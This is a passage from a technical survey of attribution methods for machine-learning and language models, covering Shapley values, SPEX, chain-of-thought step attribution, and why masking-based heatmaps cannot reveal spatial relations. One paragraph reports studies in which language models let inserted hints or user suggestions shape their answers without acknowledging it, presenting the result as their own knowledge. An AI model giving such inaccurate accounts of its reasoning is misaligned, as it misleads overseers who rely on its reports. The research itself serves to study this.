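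The user also has to choose the features, which may be words, sentences, whole documents or, in the test by Naudot and colleagues, the symptoms in a list. Larger features require less computation and leave more readable text when one is removed, but the user cannot tell from their scores which words mattered.

### Random answers and Shapley values

Language models usually pick each word at random, according to probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This interferes with Shapley values. With two features, the scores add up to

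$$\tfrac12\big[v(1) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(12) - v(2)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(2) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(12) - v(1)\big]$$

The first two terms are the score of feature 1 and the last two are the score of feature 2. $v(1)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as does $v(2)$, so both cancel and leave $v(12) - v(\emptyset)$, which is the completeness property. But if the software reruns the model for every term, $v(1)$ might come out as 0.8 the first time and 0.6 the second. The two values then don't cancel, and the total is off by 0.1.

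Naudot and colleagues restore completeness by storing the first result for each group of features and reusing it, which also reduces the number of model calls from about $d \cdot 2^d$ to $2^d$. They warn that reusing results can make the model look less random than it is. Each stored result still comes from a separate random answer, so if the model ignores a feature, the outputs with and without it will usually differ a little and give the feature a nonzero score. Naudot and colleagues count the zero-score property as satisfied because they apply it to the measured outputs, not to the model's average behaviour. Averaging several answers for each group reduces the noise in the scores. Using the probability of a fixed answer avoids it, since computing a probability involves no random choice.

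They also tried two methods that need less computation. One removes a single feature at a time, and the other computes Shapley values within a small window that slides along the prompt. Neither is complete. In tests of gpt-4.1-mini on lists of four to ten symptoms, the version with stored results agreed most consistently with ordinary Shapley values, and the method that removes one symptom at a time agreed least consistently.

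### Searching for interactions among a thousand features

When a question requires several facts, attribution methods need to score groups of features, but a long prompt contains too many groups to test them all. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles inputs of about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few groups matter and choosing which features to mask so that it can find those groups.

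SPEX writes each mask as a binary vector $\mathbf{m}$, with a 1 for every feature it keeps and a 0 for every feature it hides. It then treats the model's output as a Fourier expansion, a sum with one term for each possible group:

$$f(\mathbf{m}) = \sum_{\mathbf{k}} (-1)^{\langle \mathbf{m}, \mathbf{k} \rangle} F(\mathbf{k})$$

The vector $\mathbf{k}$ marks the members of a group, and $\langle \mathbf{m}, \mathbf{k} \rangle$ is the number of members that the mask keeps. The group's coefficient $F(\mathbf{k})$ counts positively if that number is even and negatively if it is odd. For example, an AND of two features is

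$$m_1 m_2 = \tfrac14 - \tfrac14(-1)^{m_1} - \tfrac14(-1)^{m_2} + \tfrac14(-1)^{m_1 + m_2}$$

The coefficients contain the same information as the Harsanyi dividends of the previous section (here, multiplying the last coefficient by 4 gives the pair's dividend of 1), but they are less sensitive to noise. The dividend of a group of ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so small errors can build up, while a Fourier coefficient is an average.

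The method depends on sparsity, meaning that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. Kang and colleagues also expect each large coefficient to involve usually fewer than five features. For reviews of more than a thousand words, SPEX ended up with only 82 coefficients on average.

To find the large coefficients, SPEX draws a random grid of zeros and ones with $b$ rows and a column for each feature. Combining the rows in every possible way gives $2^b$ masks. The outputs for these masks are too few to determine every coefficient, but they determine $2^b$ totals (256 when $b = 8$), and each coefficient contributes to exactly one total. Since large coefficients are rare, many totals contain just one large coefficient and many tiny ones.

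Such a total gives the size of the large coefficient but not the group of features it belongs to. SPEX therefore repeats the runs after switching certain features between hidden and kept in every mask. If the group contains an odd number of switched features, its coefficient changes sign. Each repetition thus gives one bit of information about which features are in the group.

An error-correcting code determines which features to flip. Such codes let a receiver reconstruct a message even if noise has corrupted some of its bits. In SPEX, the message is the list of the group's members, and the noise comes from the small coefficients in the same total. A standard decoding algorithm recovers the group as long as the number of members plus the number of wrong bits is at most five. SPEX then subtracts the group's coefficient from the other totals it contributes to, which may leave another large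 coefficient alone in one of them, and repeats the process until it can decode no more groups.

The settings in the paper fix the number of model calls. SPEX uses three random grids with 256 masks each. For 1,000 features, a code that can correct five errors needs 55 sets of flips, and the unflipped masks make 56:

$$3 \times 2^8 \times 56 = 43{,}008$$

That is less than a tenth of the 499,500 pairs and far less than the 166 million groups of three, but it is still a lot of calls to explain one answer.

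### What the group scores add

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, using a version of the small language model DistilBERT trained to classify sentiment. They also tested it on two sets of questions, DROP and HotpotQA, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and HotpotQA requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. The features were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. They used the scores to predict each model's output for 10,000 random masks per input, and measured the fit by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a method no better than always predicting the average.

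| Data | Features per input | $R^2$ of SPEX | $R^2$ of LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Kang and colleagues report that SPEX gains up to 20% over single-feature scores on long inputs. On inputs short enough to score every pair, SPEX had little or no advantage over other interaction methods. For HotpotQA prompts of 32 to 63 sentences, a method limited to single sentences and pairs reached 0.59, while SPEX reached 0.57.

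A random mask hides about half of the input, so these figures measure how well the scores predict the model's response when much of the text is missing. They are weaker evidence of how well the scores predict its response to small changes in the full prompt.

One case study includes a more direct check. It uses a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. A final sentence adds that pulling it might cause physical strain. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave the correct answer, not to pull the lever, only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave many words in the final sentence negative scores, even though the sentence should have helped. Deleting it raised accuracy to 20.8%.

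*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by making another assumption, that when a large group has a big coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In tests on reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member from a top group were also top groups. Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one feature at a time, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs on random masks, as Thies and colleagues later did, and reads the Fourier coefficients off the trees.

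On the same two tasks, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. Across four datasets, it predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than single-feature scores. The reduction in calls may not carry over to 1,000 features, since the longest inputs in the main comparisons had about 500. Those comparisons used two to eight times $d \log_2 d$ calls for $d$ features, which is 1,300 to 5,300 calls for 100 features and 20,000 to 80,000 for 1,000.

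The assumption also fails for XOR, where the pair of features has a large coefficient but each feature alone has a coefficient of zero. When a tree is built one split at a time, splitting on either feature first doesn't improve its fit, so the method may miss comparisons such as "the blocks are different colours".

### Agreement with human-marked sentences

In the HotpotQA dataset, people marked the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction methods, with fewer model calls. For one prompt of 128 sentences, its top-scoring group of three was exactly the three that people had marked.

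A large attribution score for a group of sentences is good evidence that the model's answer depended on them, but much weaker evidence that the model reasoned from one to the next. For example, a question might ask where the director of a film was born, when one sentence in the prompt names the director and another gives the director's birthplace. A model that finds the name and then looks up the birthplace needs both sentences, so the pair will have a large score. But a model that has partly memorized the answer, and assigns it high probability only when both sentences support it, could produce the same score. The score doesn't record the order in which the model used the sentences, so it cannot show which fact led to which. A better test would replace the director's name with the name of another person whose birthplace is also in the prompt. A model that connects the two facts should then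 give that person's birthplace.

The measure of agreement is also lenient. It averages the share of each group's members that people had marked, over the ten top-scoring groups, so a group of one marked sentence scores as high as a group of all three. People marked what a person would need, so agreement with their marks makes an explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

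Scores for words can also follow patterns that have nothing to do with the task. To look for such patterns, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) built an unsolvable task in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. They generated random sequences of 20 tokens, the words or punctuation marks that a model reads, and labelled each sequence at random. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, and another contained only "table", "the" and full stops. In the third, every sequence was a different ordering of the same punctuation marks. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on 8,000 sequences from each dataset, ten times with different random seeds. As expected, the models did no better than chance.

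Kamp and colleagues then recorded which token each attribution method scored highest. With no real signal, the top token should be equally likely to be in any position. The table shows how unevenly the top tokens were spread across positions, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (the maximum), averaged over both models and all three datasets.

| Method | Preference for positions | Preference for tokens |
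|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Gradient times input | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The plain gradient had the strongest biases. On full stops and commas with ModernBERT, it selected the first token far more often than any other. Integrated Gradients spread its selections more evenly over positions but was biased towards full stops. BERT usually produced stronger position biases, and ModernBERT stronger token biases.

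Kamp and colleagues attribute these preferences mainly to the methods, but the models may also contribute. A model trained on random labels does not necessarily ignore its input, and its output may really be more sensitive to the first token. But the models can't be the whole explanation, because the preferences differed between methods applied to the same trained models.

In a second experiment, the models had to decide whether a text describes causes and effects, which they did almost perfectly. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal. Every set of three appeared in all six orders, so a method with no preference for position should have picked each position equally often. For BERT, the methods picked the last sentence slightly more often, especially in texts with no causal content. LIME on BERT mostly highlighted causal verbs, while Integrated Gradients on ModernBERT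 also highlighted punctuation and words such as "the".

Two standard measures of faithfulness, one that removes the top-scoring token and one that removes all the others, did not detect the plain gradient's bias toward certain tokens on the random data. Both measures were close to zero for every method because the models had learned nothing useful, so removing tokens hardly changed their predictions.

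### Written steps as inputs

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next. Credit for an answer can therefore go to the question, to a written step, or to the question through its effect on a step.

Consider the question "Ann has three boxes of four apples. She eats two. How many are left?" A model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then answers "12 − 2 = 10". We can ask whether the answer depends on the sentence about the boxes, or on the written step, in several ways:

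| Change | What the model has to work with | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the boxes, keep the step | The 12 in the step | 10 |
| Delete the boxes, let the model rewrite the step | No way to get to 12 | Not 10 |
| Delete the step, ask for the answer at once | The whole question | 10, if the model can multiply without writing |
| Change the step to "3 × 4 = 13" | A false step and the whole question | 11, if the model trusts the step |

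The sentence about the boxes has no direct effect on the answer (first row), but its total effect, which includes its influence through the step, is decisive (second row). The step itself appears useless in the third row and decisive in the fourth.

Many attribution methods for generated text measure only the prompt's direct effect. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, include indirect effects by scoring every sentence's influence on every later one and multiplying the scores along each path. Suppose 60% of the answer's attribution comes from the intermediate step and 40% from "She eats two", and all of the step's attribution comes from the sentence about the boxes. The sentence about the boxes has a direct score of 0, but its score with paths included is $0 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. The score for "She eats two" remains 0.4.

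Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, using versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the fraction of needed sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. Path scores did better than direct ones in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average, but the best result was 0.64, so more than a third of the needed sentences still got too much or too little credit. They also deleted high-scoring sentences and measured the drop in the answer's probability, and path scores did better in all of these tests.

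Multiplying scores along paths can still credit an input that had no effect on the answer. For example, the name "Ann" might affect only the wording of a step, while the answer depends only on the number in that step. The product would still give the name some credit for the answer. The method also sets negative scores to zero before multiplying, so it cannot show that a sentence made the answer less likely.

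A written step can state a relation, such as "the handle is left of the spout". Changing "left" to "right" in that step and rerunning the model shows whether the answer depends on the stated relation, which no heatmap of the picture can show. This test does not show how the model came to write "left".

### Which steps matter

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of measuring a step's importance in solutions written by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The solutions, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems, averaged 144 sentences.

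One way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the reasoning after it and make the model answer immediately, 100 times. By this measure, calculations mattered most, because they changed the distribution of answers more than any other kind of sentence. The other way is to go back to the start of the sentence and have the model write the rest of the solution 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times without it, counting only the cases where the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. By this second measure, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back to reconsider.

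The two results are compatible. If the model has to answer immediately, it needs the number a calculation supplies, but if it was going to do that calculation anyway, removing one written version changes little. A plan determines which calculations the model does. One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model initially works toward 20, counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three. In a solution like this, a decision to check the leading digit could matter more than any of the arithmetic that follows.

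Bogdan and colleagues also estimated direct effects by blocking the model's access to one sentence while keeping the rest of the text fixed. These estimates had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the resampling results, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling includes indirect effects, but how steps rank on one measure is a poor guide to how they rank on the other.

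If researchers remove a sentence from a model's reasoning, the model often writes the same idea again a few lines later, which makes the sentence look unimportant. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore counts how many times researchers must intervene before an idea stops reappearing, and measures the effect of keeping it out of the whole solution. Distance distorts measurements of direct effects, because changing a sentence affects its neighbours more than distant text, almost regardless of content. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) corrects for this by comparing the effect between each pair of sentences with the average for pairs the same distance apart, and counts a dependency only if the effect is at least eight times that average.

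Removing whole passages can show which parts of a plan a model acts on. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), three language models wrote out their thinking before choosing a move in a game. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of the time. Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed it in at most 1.2% of cases. Deleting passages about what might happen many moves ahead made almost no difference. The decisions rested mainly on how the models rated the immediate moves, even though the passages about later moves read like careful planning. In two of the three models, the choice usually stayed the same even without the discussion of the chosen move, so the written text was not the only basis for it.

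A jump in the probability of the final answer may not identify an important reasoning step. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut the reasoning off at such jumps and found that, on average, the answer did not depend on those steps more than on others, possibly because the text before the jump already contained enough to reach the same answer.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studies how reliance on the question changes during reasoning. Its method, AttriCoT, deletes each sentence of the question and each written step in turn, keeps all the other text, and records how the probability of every later step changes. Across four models and several kinds of problem, the early steps depended heavily on the question. That dependence then declined, but it generally rose again between the middle of the text and about four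 fifths of the way through, with the rise coming later for harder problems. The researchers suggest that the models were going back to the question to check an answer, but they have yet to confirm this. The scores measure direct effects, like the first row of the apple example, because the later text stays fixed, so a low score in the middle does not mean that the question had stopped mattering.

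AttriCoT did better than the sentence-blocking method of Bogdan and colleagues in 19 of 20 comparisons. The test somewhat favoured AttriCoT, since both delete text and record the change in the same probability. Wei and colleagues also asked the models to rank the earlier sentences by importance. On school mathematics problems, these rankings scored at most about half as well as AttriCoT.

Other experiments suggest that a model's own account is no substitute for intervention. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three models and compared 45,000 answers with and without them. The hints influenced the answers, but the models did not acknowledge it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trained models to report whether a user's suggestion had influenced them, using labels that recorded whether the suggestion had changed the answer. This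 worked much better than instructions alone, but one model with 8 billion parameters still made mistakes in 339 of 2,121 responses. When it failed to report an influence, it usually presented the answer as its own knowledge.

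## Why masking-based scores cannot tell which relation a model uses

An image classifier produces no reasoning steps for us to edit, so we need another way to test whether it relies on a relation such as "the handle is left of the spout". A model uses a relation if its output changes when the relation changes while every concept involved stays in the picture. In this example, we would change only the arrangement of the handle and the spout, without removing either.

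This is a stricter condition than using the concepts. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, note that if a heatmap highlights two blocks, a reader can't tell whether the classifier only needs both blocks to be present or needs them in a particular arrangement. Suppose a picture has a green block in its left half and a blue block in its right half, on an empty background. Three classifiers with different rules all answer yes:

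| Classifier answers yes if | Original picture | One block removed | Blocks swapped | Both blocks moved into the right half, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both blocks are present | yes | no | yes | yes |
| B: green is left of blue | yes | no | no | yes |
| C: blue is present and green is in the left half | yes | no | no | no |

All three models use the concepts, since each changes its answer when a block disappears, but only B uses the relation. C uses the green block's absolute position, a shortcut that happens to coincide with the relation in this picture. Swapping the blocks distinguishes A from B but not B from C, because the swap also moves the green block out of the left half. To distinguish B from C, we have to move both blocks together, which changes their positions but not the relation.

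Using a relation is also different from having an interaction between the blocks, where the effect of one block depends on whether the other is present. A has such an interaction but ignores the arrangement. A model can also use the relation without any interaction. Suppose a model outputs the blue block's column number minus the green block's, and a missing block counts as 0. With green in column 2 and blue in column 6, the output is 4. Removing the green block gives 6, removing the blue block gives −2, and removing both gives 0, so the pair term is $4 - 6 + 2 + 0 = 0$. The output still depends on the blocks' relative position, since swapping them changes it from 4 to −4 and moving both one column to the right leaves it at 4.

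### Two classifiers with identical scores

On masked copies of the original picture, classifiers A and B both answer yes only when both blocks are visible, and masking parts of the empty background changes neither answer. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, each block therefore has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both classifiers, and the pair has a Harsanyi dividend of 1. LIME fits the same surrogate to both if it uses the same masked copies. The Symbolic XAI query "green AND blue" also gets the same score for both if its terms come from masking.

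The argument has three premises:

1. Masking a block removes it and leaves everything else where it was.
2. A and B give the same answer whenever a block is missing or green is left of blue.
3. The method computes its scores only from the outputs on masked copies.

In every masked copy of the original picture, either a block is missing or green is still left of blue. A and B therefore give the same output on all $2^d$ copies. Any score computed from these outputs, including interaction scores for groups of every size, must be the same for both classifiers, however much computation is used.

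The argument works for any relation that holds in the picture. Suppose that green is left of blue, that the blocks are in the same row and that they do not touch. A classifier could require both blocks and any subset of these three conditions, including none. That makes eight classifiers, all with identical scores. The scores also cannot distinguish the column-number model from one that adds 6 for a blue block and −2 for a green one, wherever they are, because the two models give the same output on every masked copy.

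The masked copies do not include the swapped picture. A outputs 1 for it and B outputs 0, so one extra run tells them apart. Rabold and colleagues built LIME-Aleph, a method that automates such swaps.

### Testing the premises

Masking does not always leave an empty space. Many versions of SHAP fill the gap with values from other inputs, which can bring a block back in a new place. Take a picture with only two cells, green on the left and blue on the right, and suppose the software fills a masked cell with green or blue at random. The average outputs are now:

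| Classifier | Both cells masked | One cell masked | Nothing masked | Shapley value of each cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/8 |

The scores differ because the random copies sometimes include the swapped picture. But a user who sees only 3/8 and 3/8 can't infer "left of" from them. In a two-cell picture, the relation also can't be distinguished from absolute position. In larger pictures, random patches will rarely recreate a whole block in a useful place.

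A and B also agree exactly on every masked copy, which two trained networks are unlikely to do. One network may respond more strongly to half a block, for example, and their scores will then differ for reasons that may have nothing to do with the relation. A more useful question is whether networks that have learned different relations get similar scores in practice.

Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, tested this on sequences of eight symbols. They trained networks on three rules. The answer is yes under the first rule if the sequence begins with two equal symbols, as in 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, under the second if two equal symbols are next to each other anywhere, and under the third if two equal symbols appear in any positions. The networks got at least 98% of test sequences right. Lu and Datta then computed Shapley values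 on 1,000 sequences that begin with two equal symbols, so the answer is yes under all three rules.

The three kinds of network had identical Shapley explanations, in which the first two symbols shared the credit equally and the other six got none. Masking replaced a symbol with a random one from a vocabulary of 200. The replacement would seldom match any particular neighbour, so it worked much like a blank. The networks learned their rules from data, and nobody designed them to fool the method. The scores showed which symbols mattered, but not whether a network used a fixed position, a relation, or the mere presence of a pair.

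Gradient methods use more than masked copies. A slope measures the effect of a tiny change to any pixel, including a faint trace of blue to the left of the green block. That trace might lower the output of a network that has learned B's rule but not affect one that has learned A's, so the two heatmaps could differ. But if B's rule takes effect only when a blue block on the left is clearly visible, A and B will have the same slopes at the original picture. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline fades both blocks in at their original positions, so the two classifiers can also have the same slopes along the whole path.

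Layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM also use a network's internal activations and weights. These may well differ between A and B, but they may equally differ between two networks that both follow B's rule. To learn which relation a network uses from its heatmap, we would need a method of interpreting heatmaps that works for networks we don't already understand.

Comparing heatmaps from several pictures can reveal that the arrangement of the blocks matters, but in this example the heatmaps add nothing to what the outputs already show. If we swap the blocks, B's output falls to 0, and its Shapley values fall from 1/2 each to 0 each. Either change shows that the arrangement matters, and we have to compute the output anyway to get the Shapley values.

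### Heatmaps from models that judge relations

Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position*, describe two pictures that contain the same two triangles at different angles to each other. A network may correctly put the pictures in different classes while the heatmaps highlight the same triangles in both. They also applied five attribution methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, to two networks trained to estimate the distance to the nearest vehicle in street scenes and the orientation of simple shapes. LIME gave the nearest vehicle a positive score, but nothing in the heatmap showed that the vehicle's distance mattered. A network that distinguishes cars from planes could have produced the same heatmap. Tomaszewska and Biecek judged these examples by eye and did not make heatmaps for such a network, so this is more an illustration than a test.

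An earlier experiment had a similar problem. In *Identifying Spatial Relations in Images using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Haldekar, Ganesan and Oates (2017) trained a network to recognise relations such as "above" and "behind", then covered parts of each picture to see how the output changed. For "behind", an important area lay between a ball and a lamp. For "above", the network sometimes responded to the gap between the objects. This suggests that the network did more than detect objects, since an object detector would have little reason to use the gap. But Tomaszewska and Biecek point out that without the captions, it would be hard to tell which relation each heatmap was supposed to show.

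Tan, Feng and Du (2026), in *CREG*, tried a fixed rule for reading direction from a heatmap. They asked models that process both pictures and text whether a target object was left of, right of, above or below a reference object. They then divided the picture into eight compass sectors around the reference object and added up the attribution in each, giving nearby areas more weight. They took the sector with the highest total as the heatmap's direction and compared it with the true direction from the reference object to the target.

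On 300 photographs, the best attribution method, which combines attention weights with gradients, was off by an average of 49.4°. Grad-CAM was off by 53.5°, and random attributions by 94.2°. Integrated Gradients, tried on only 60 photographs, was off by 79.1°. Colouring in the target's bounding box, without using the model, gave an error of 15.0°.

That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because a heatmap that highlights a target on the left will point left whether the model used the relation or only recognised the object. A small error would therefore not show that the model used the relation, and a large error could mean that the heatmap also highlighted other things.

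A better test by Tan and colleagues kept the picture fixed and computed one heatmap for each of the four answers. If heatmaps reflected the relation, the one for "left" should differ from the one for "right". The compass readings for opposite answers were almost the same, with a divergence of 0.004, where 0 means identical distributions. A measure of whether the readings followed the chosen answer was 24.9%, where chance gives 25%. Swapping the roles of the two objects in the question shifted the compass reading more, by an average of 98.5°, so the heatmaps did respond to the question, but perhaps only to which object it asked about.

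The compass itself can detect direction. When Tan and colleagues made artificial heatmaps that mixed the target's position with a signal pointing 90° away, the reading followed the added signal in 63% of cases once that signal made up 30% of the mixture. A more serious doubt is that the model may not have used the relation much, since it chose correctly only 55.4% of the time on one set of questions and 41.9% on another. But extra training raised its accuracy on the first set from 55.4% to 73.8% without reducing the compass error, which went from 61.1° to 61.7°.

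### Turning relations into features

The two-classifier argument does not apply if the relation is itself a feature. For the block picture, we could use the green block, the blue block and their arrangement as three features. "Masking" the arrangement would mean swapping the blocks. In A, the Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, in that order. In B, all three features are needed for a yes, so each gets 1/3.

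C also gives each feature 1/3, because the swap changes the green block's absolute position as well as the relation. The score for "arrangement" measures the effect of whatever change the software makes to mask that feature, so someone has to choose that change carefully.

Lu and Datta made this choice in two ways for their sequences. They gave every symbol a second feature, which is present when the symbol is in its proper place. The software shuffles the symbols whose order features are absent. In one version, the remaining symbols stay in their exact positions. In the other, they may shift together along the sequence, keeping their order and spacing. The results separated the three networks:

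| Rule for the two equal symbols | Order features with credit, exact positions kept | Order features with credit, shifts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | First two | All eight, about equally |
| Next to each other | First two | First two |
| Anywhere | None | None |

When shifts are allowed, moving any symbol can push the pair away from the start, so the credit spreads over all the order features for the network that needs the pair there. The other network only needs the members of the pair to be next to each other, so it doesn't matter where the pair ends up.

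Lu and Datta found both kinds of failure in language models. A model based on BERT wrongly judged that "The doctors visited the lawyers" implies "The lawyers visited the doctors". The words had large positive scores for that answer, and their order had small negative ones. Training on more examples of this kind improved accuracy, but the order scores did not fundamentally improve. In another task, BERT had to match a verb to a distant subject and relied on the subject's absolute position. Adding one "#" at the start of a sentence shifted the subject and caused an error. The method doubles the number of features, so Shapley values take even more computation.

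Some models receive relations as part of their input. A graph neural network processes a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms of a molecule and the bonds between them. In each layer, every node collects information from its neighbours. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, introduced GNN-LRP, which scores walks through the graph. A walk lists the node that information passes through at each layer. The method works backwards from the output, and for one common type of network the simplest version of its rule is

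$$R_{jKL\dots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK} \, h_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{J'} \sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K} \, h_{j'} w_{j'k}} \, R_{kL\dots}$$

Capital letters stand for nodes and small letters for units inside them. The activation of unit $j$ is $h_j$, the weight from $j$ to $k$ is $w_{jk}$, and $\lambda_{JK}$ is the strength of the edge from node $J$ to node $K$. This method is layer-wise relevance propagation, except that it keeps relevance that passed through $K$ and then $L$ separate from relevance that took another route. Adding up the relevance of all walks that start at a node gives an ordinary score for that node, which cannot show whether the node matters by itself or through its connections.

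GNN-LRP showed that a sentiment model given each sentence along with its grammatical structure treated "didn't like" as a combination, while a model that ignored the structure counted "like" as positive. In a network that predicts the energy of molecules, the average contribution of a bond rose from single to double to triple bonds, although the network's input did not include bond types.

A convolutional network can also be treated as a graph network whose nodes are positions in the picture. For a picture of a teapot, Schnake and colleagues found that walks in one block of layers converged on the handle, the spout and the knob. Walks in the next block converged on the centre of the teapot, where the network apparently combined the parts. The walks show more than a heatmap does, but they don't show whether the handle had to be left of the spout. Schnake and colleagues evaluated GNN-LRP by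 adding and removing nodes, and it usually did best on those tests. They did not test whether a walk's score predicts what happens when the parts change places.

The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a graph of 20 nodes, each connected to itself and to every other node, a network with three layers has $20^4 = 160{,}000$ walks. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents algorithms that find the highest-scoring walks in polynomial time. They are exact for walks between units and approximate for walks between nodes.

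For GNN-LRP, whoever built the graph chose the relations. A high score for a walk along a chemical bond or a grammatical link means that information passing along that edge mattered to the output. If the edges only connect neighbouring patches of a picture, no edge represents "left of", and a person has to interpret the walks.

BiLRP scores pairs of features from two different inputs. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, designed it for networks that turn each input into a list of $h$ numbers and measure similarity by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. BiLRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide every number among the features of its input, then combines the shares:

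$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_{im} R_{i'm}$$

$R_{im}$ is feature $i$'s share of the $m$-th number for one input, and $R_{i'm}$ is feature $i'$'s share of the same number for the other. A pair of features gets a high score if both contribute to the same numbers. The scores give weighted lines between the two inputs, which *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) describes as a bipartite graph.

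Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a network trained to count the matching digits in two sequences of six. The lines it drew between digits fitted the true matches better than those of three simpler methods. They also applied it to an image network that gave high similarity scores to pairs of old astronomical illustrations that were identical except for some rotated parts. BiLRP traced most of the similarity to elements at the centre and border that had not moved, so the high scores may not mean that the network recognised the rotated parts.

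BiLRP can find a relation because the model's output already measures one, the similarity between two inputs. A strong line between two features does not show whether they are similar in shape, colour or some other respect. The method also has no score for "left of" within a single picture.

### Which property, and what is missing

Masking never recolours an object or adds one. Masking a grey cube removes its colour and shape together, so a classifier that detects grey objects and one that detects cubes can give the same outputs on every masked copy.

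Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, trained a network on computer-generated scenes where one class always contained a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training pictures, the large cube was always grey, and a small sphere in another class was always metal, although the class also allowed rubber. The network classified 99.55% of new pictures correctly when they had the same patterns, but only 70.34% when the colour and material varied. The grey cube appeared to cause most of the drop in accuracy.

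Stammer and colleagues then retrained the network so that its Grad-CAM heatmaps would highlight the right objects. The heatmaps improved, but accuracy on the varied pictures rose only to 70.77%, because the network could still rely on the cube's colour even when the heatmap highlighted the cube. The same correction helped more on a larger dataset with seven classes, where accuracy rose from 84.50% to 89.26%.

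They had more success with a model that first lists each object in a scene with its shape, size, colour and material. With these properties as input features, Integrated Gradients could score "grey" separately. Penalising reliance on grey raised accuracy on the varied pictures of the cube class from 53.0% to 83.6%. The improvement depended on a separate entry for colour, which came from training part of the model on labelled scenes.

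If a model has no such list, a user can supply examples. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) note in *Visual-TCAV* that a heatmap can't show whether a network recognised a golf ball by its shape or its dimples. Their method compares the network's activations on pictures of dimples with its activations on random pictures, then estimates how much the activations associated with dimples contributed to the output. Two properties in the same place can therefore receive different scores, but only if the user thought to collect examples of both.

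A model's use of absence is even harder to detect because the picture contains nothing to score. Suppose a classifier answers yes if a green and a blue block are present and no red block is. If a picture has no red block, neither does any masked copy of it, so the classifier gives the same outputs as A. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. A network might identify an Irish setter partly by the absence of a Sussex spaniel's snout, but a heatmap for a picture of a setter cannot highlight the missing snout.

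Hesse and colleagues propose scoring a class on pictures from other classes, such as computing "Irish setter" scores on pictures of spaniels, and looking for negative areas. They built a small network with one output for left-to-right motion minus right-to-left motion and another for the average of the two. When the input contained only left-to-right motion, ordinary heatmaps did not show that the first output depended on the absence of the opposite motion. When the input contained both, the right-to-left part received a negative score for that output. They caution that noise can also produce negative scores, so a negative area doesn't by itself prove that the network relies on an absence.

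## Explaining image classifiers by logical rules about parts and positions

A logical rule can express a spatial relation such as "the spout is right of the handle", which a heatmap cannot. Several research groups have therefore built surrogate models from such rules, so that people can read the rules in place of an image classifier. Most of this work uses inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that Stephen Muggleton introduced in 1991.

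### Learning a rule from examples

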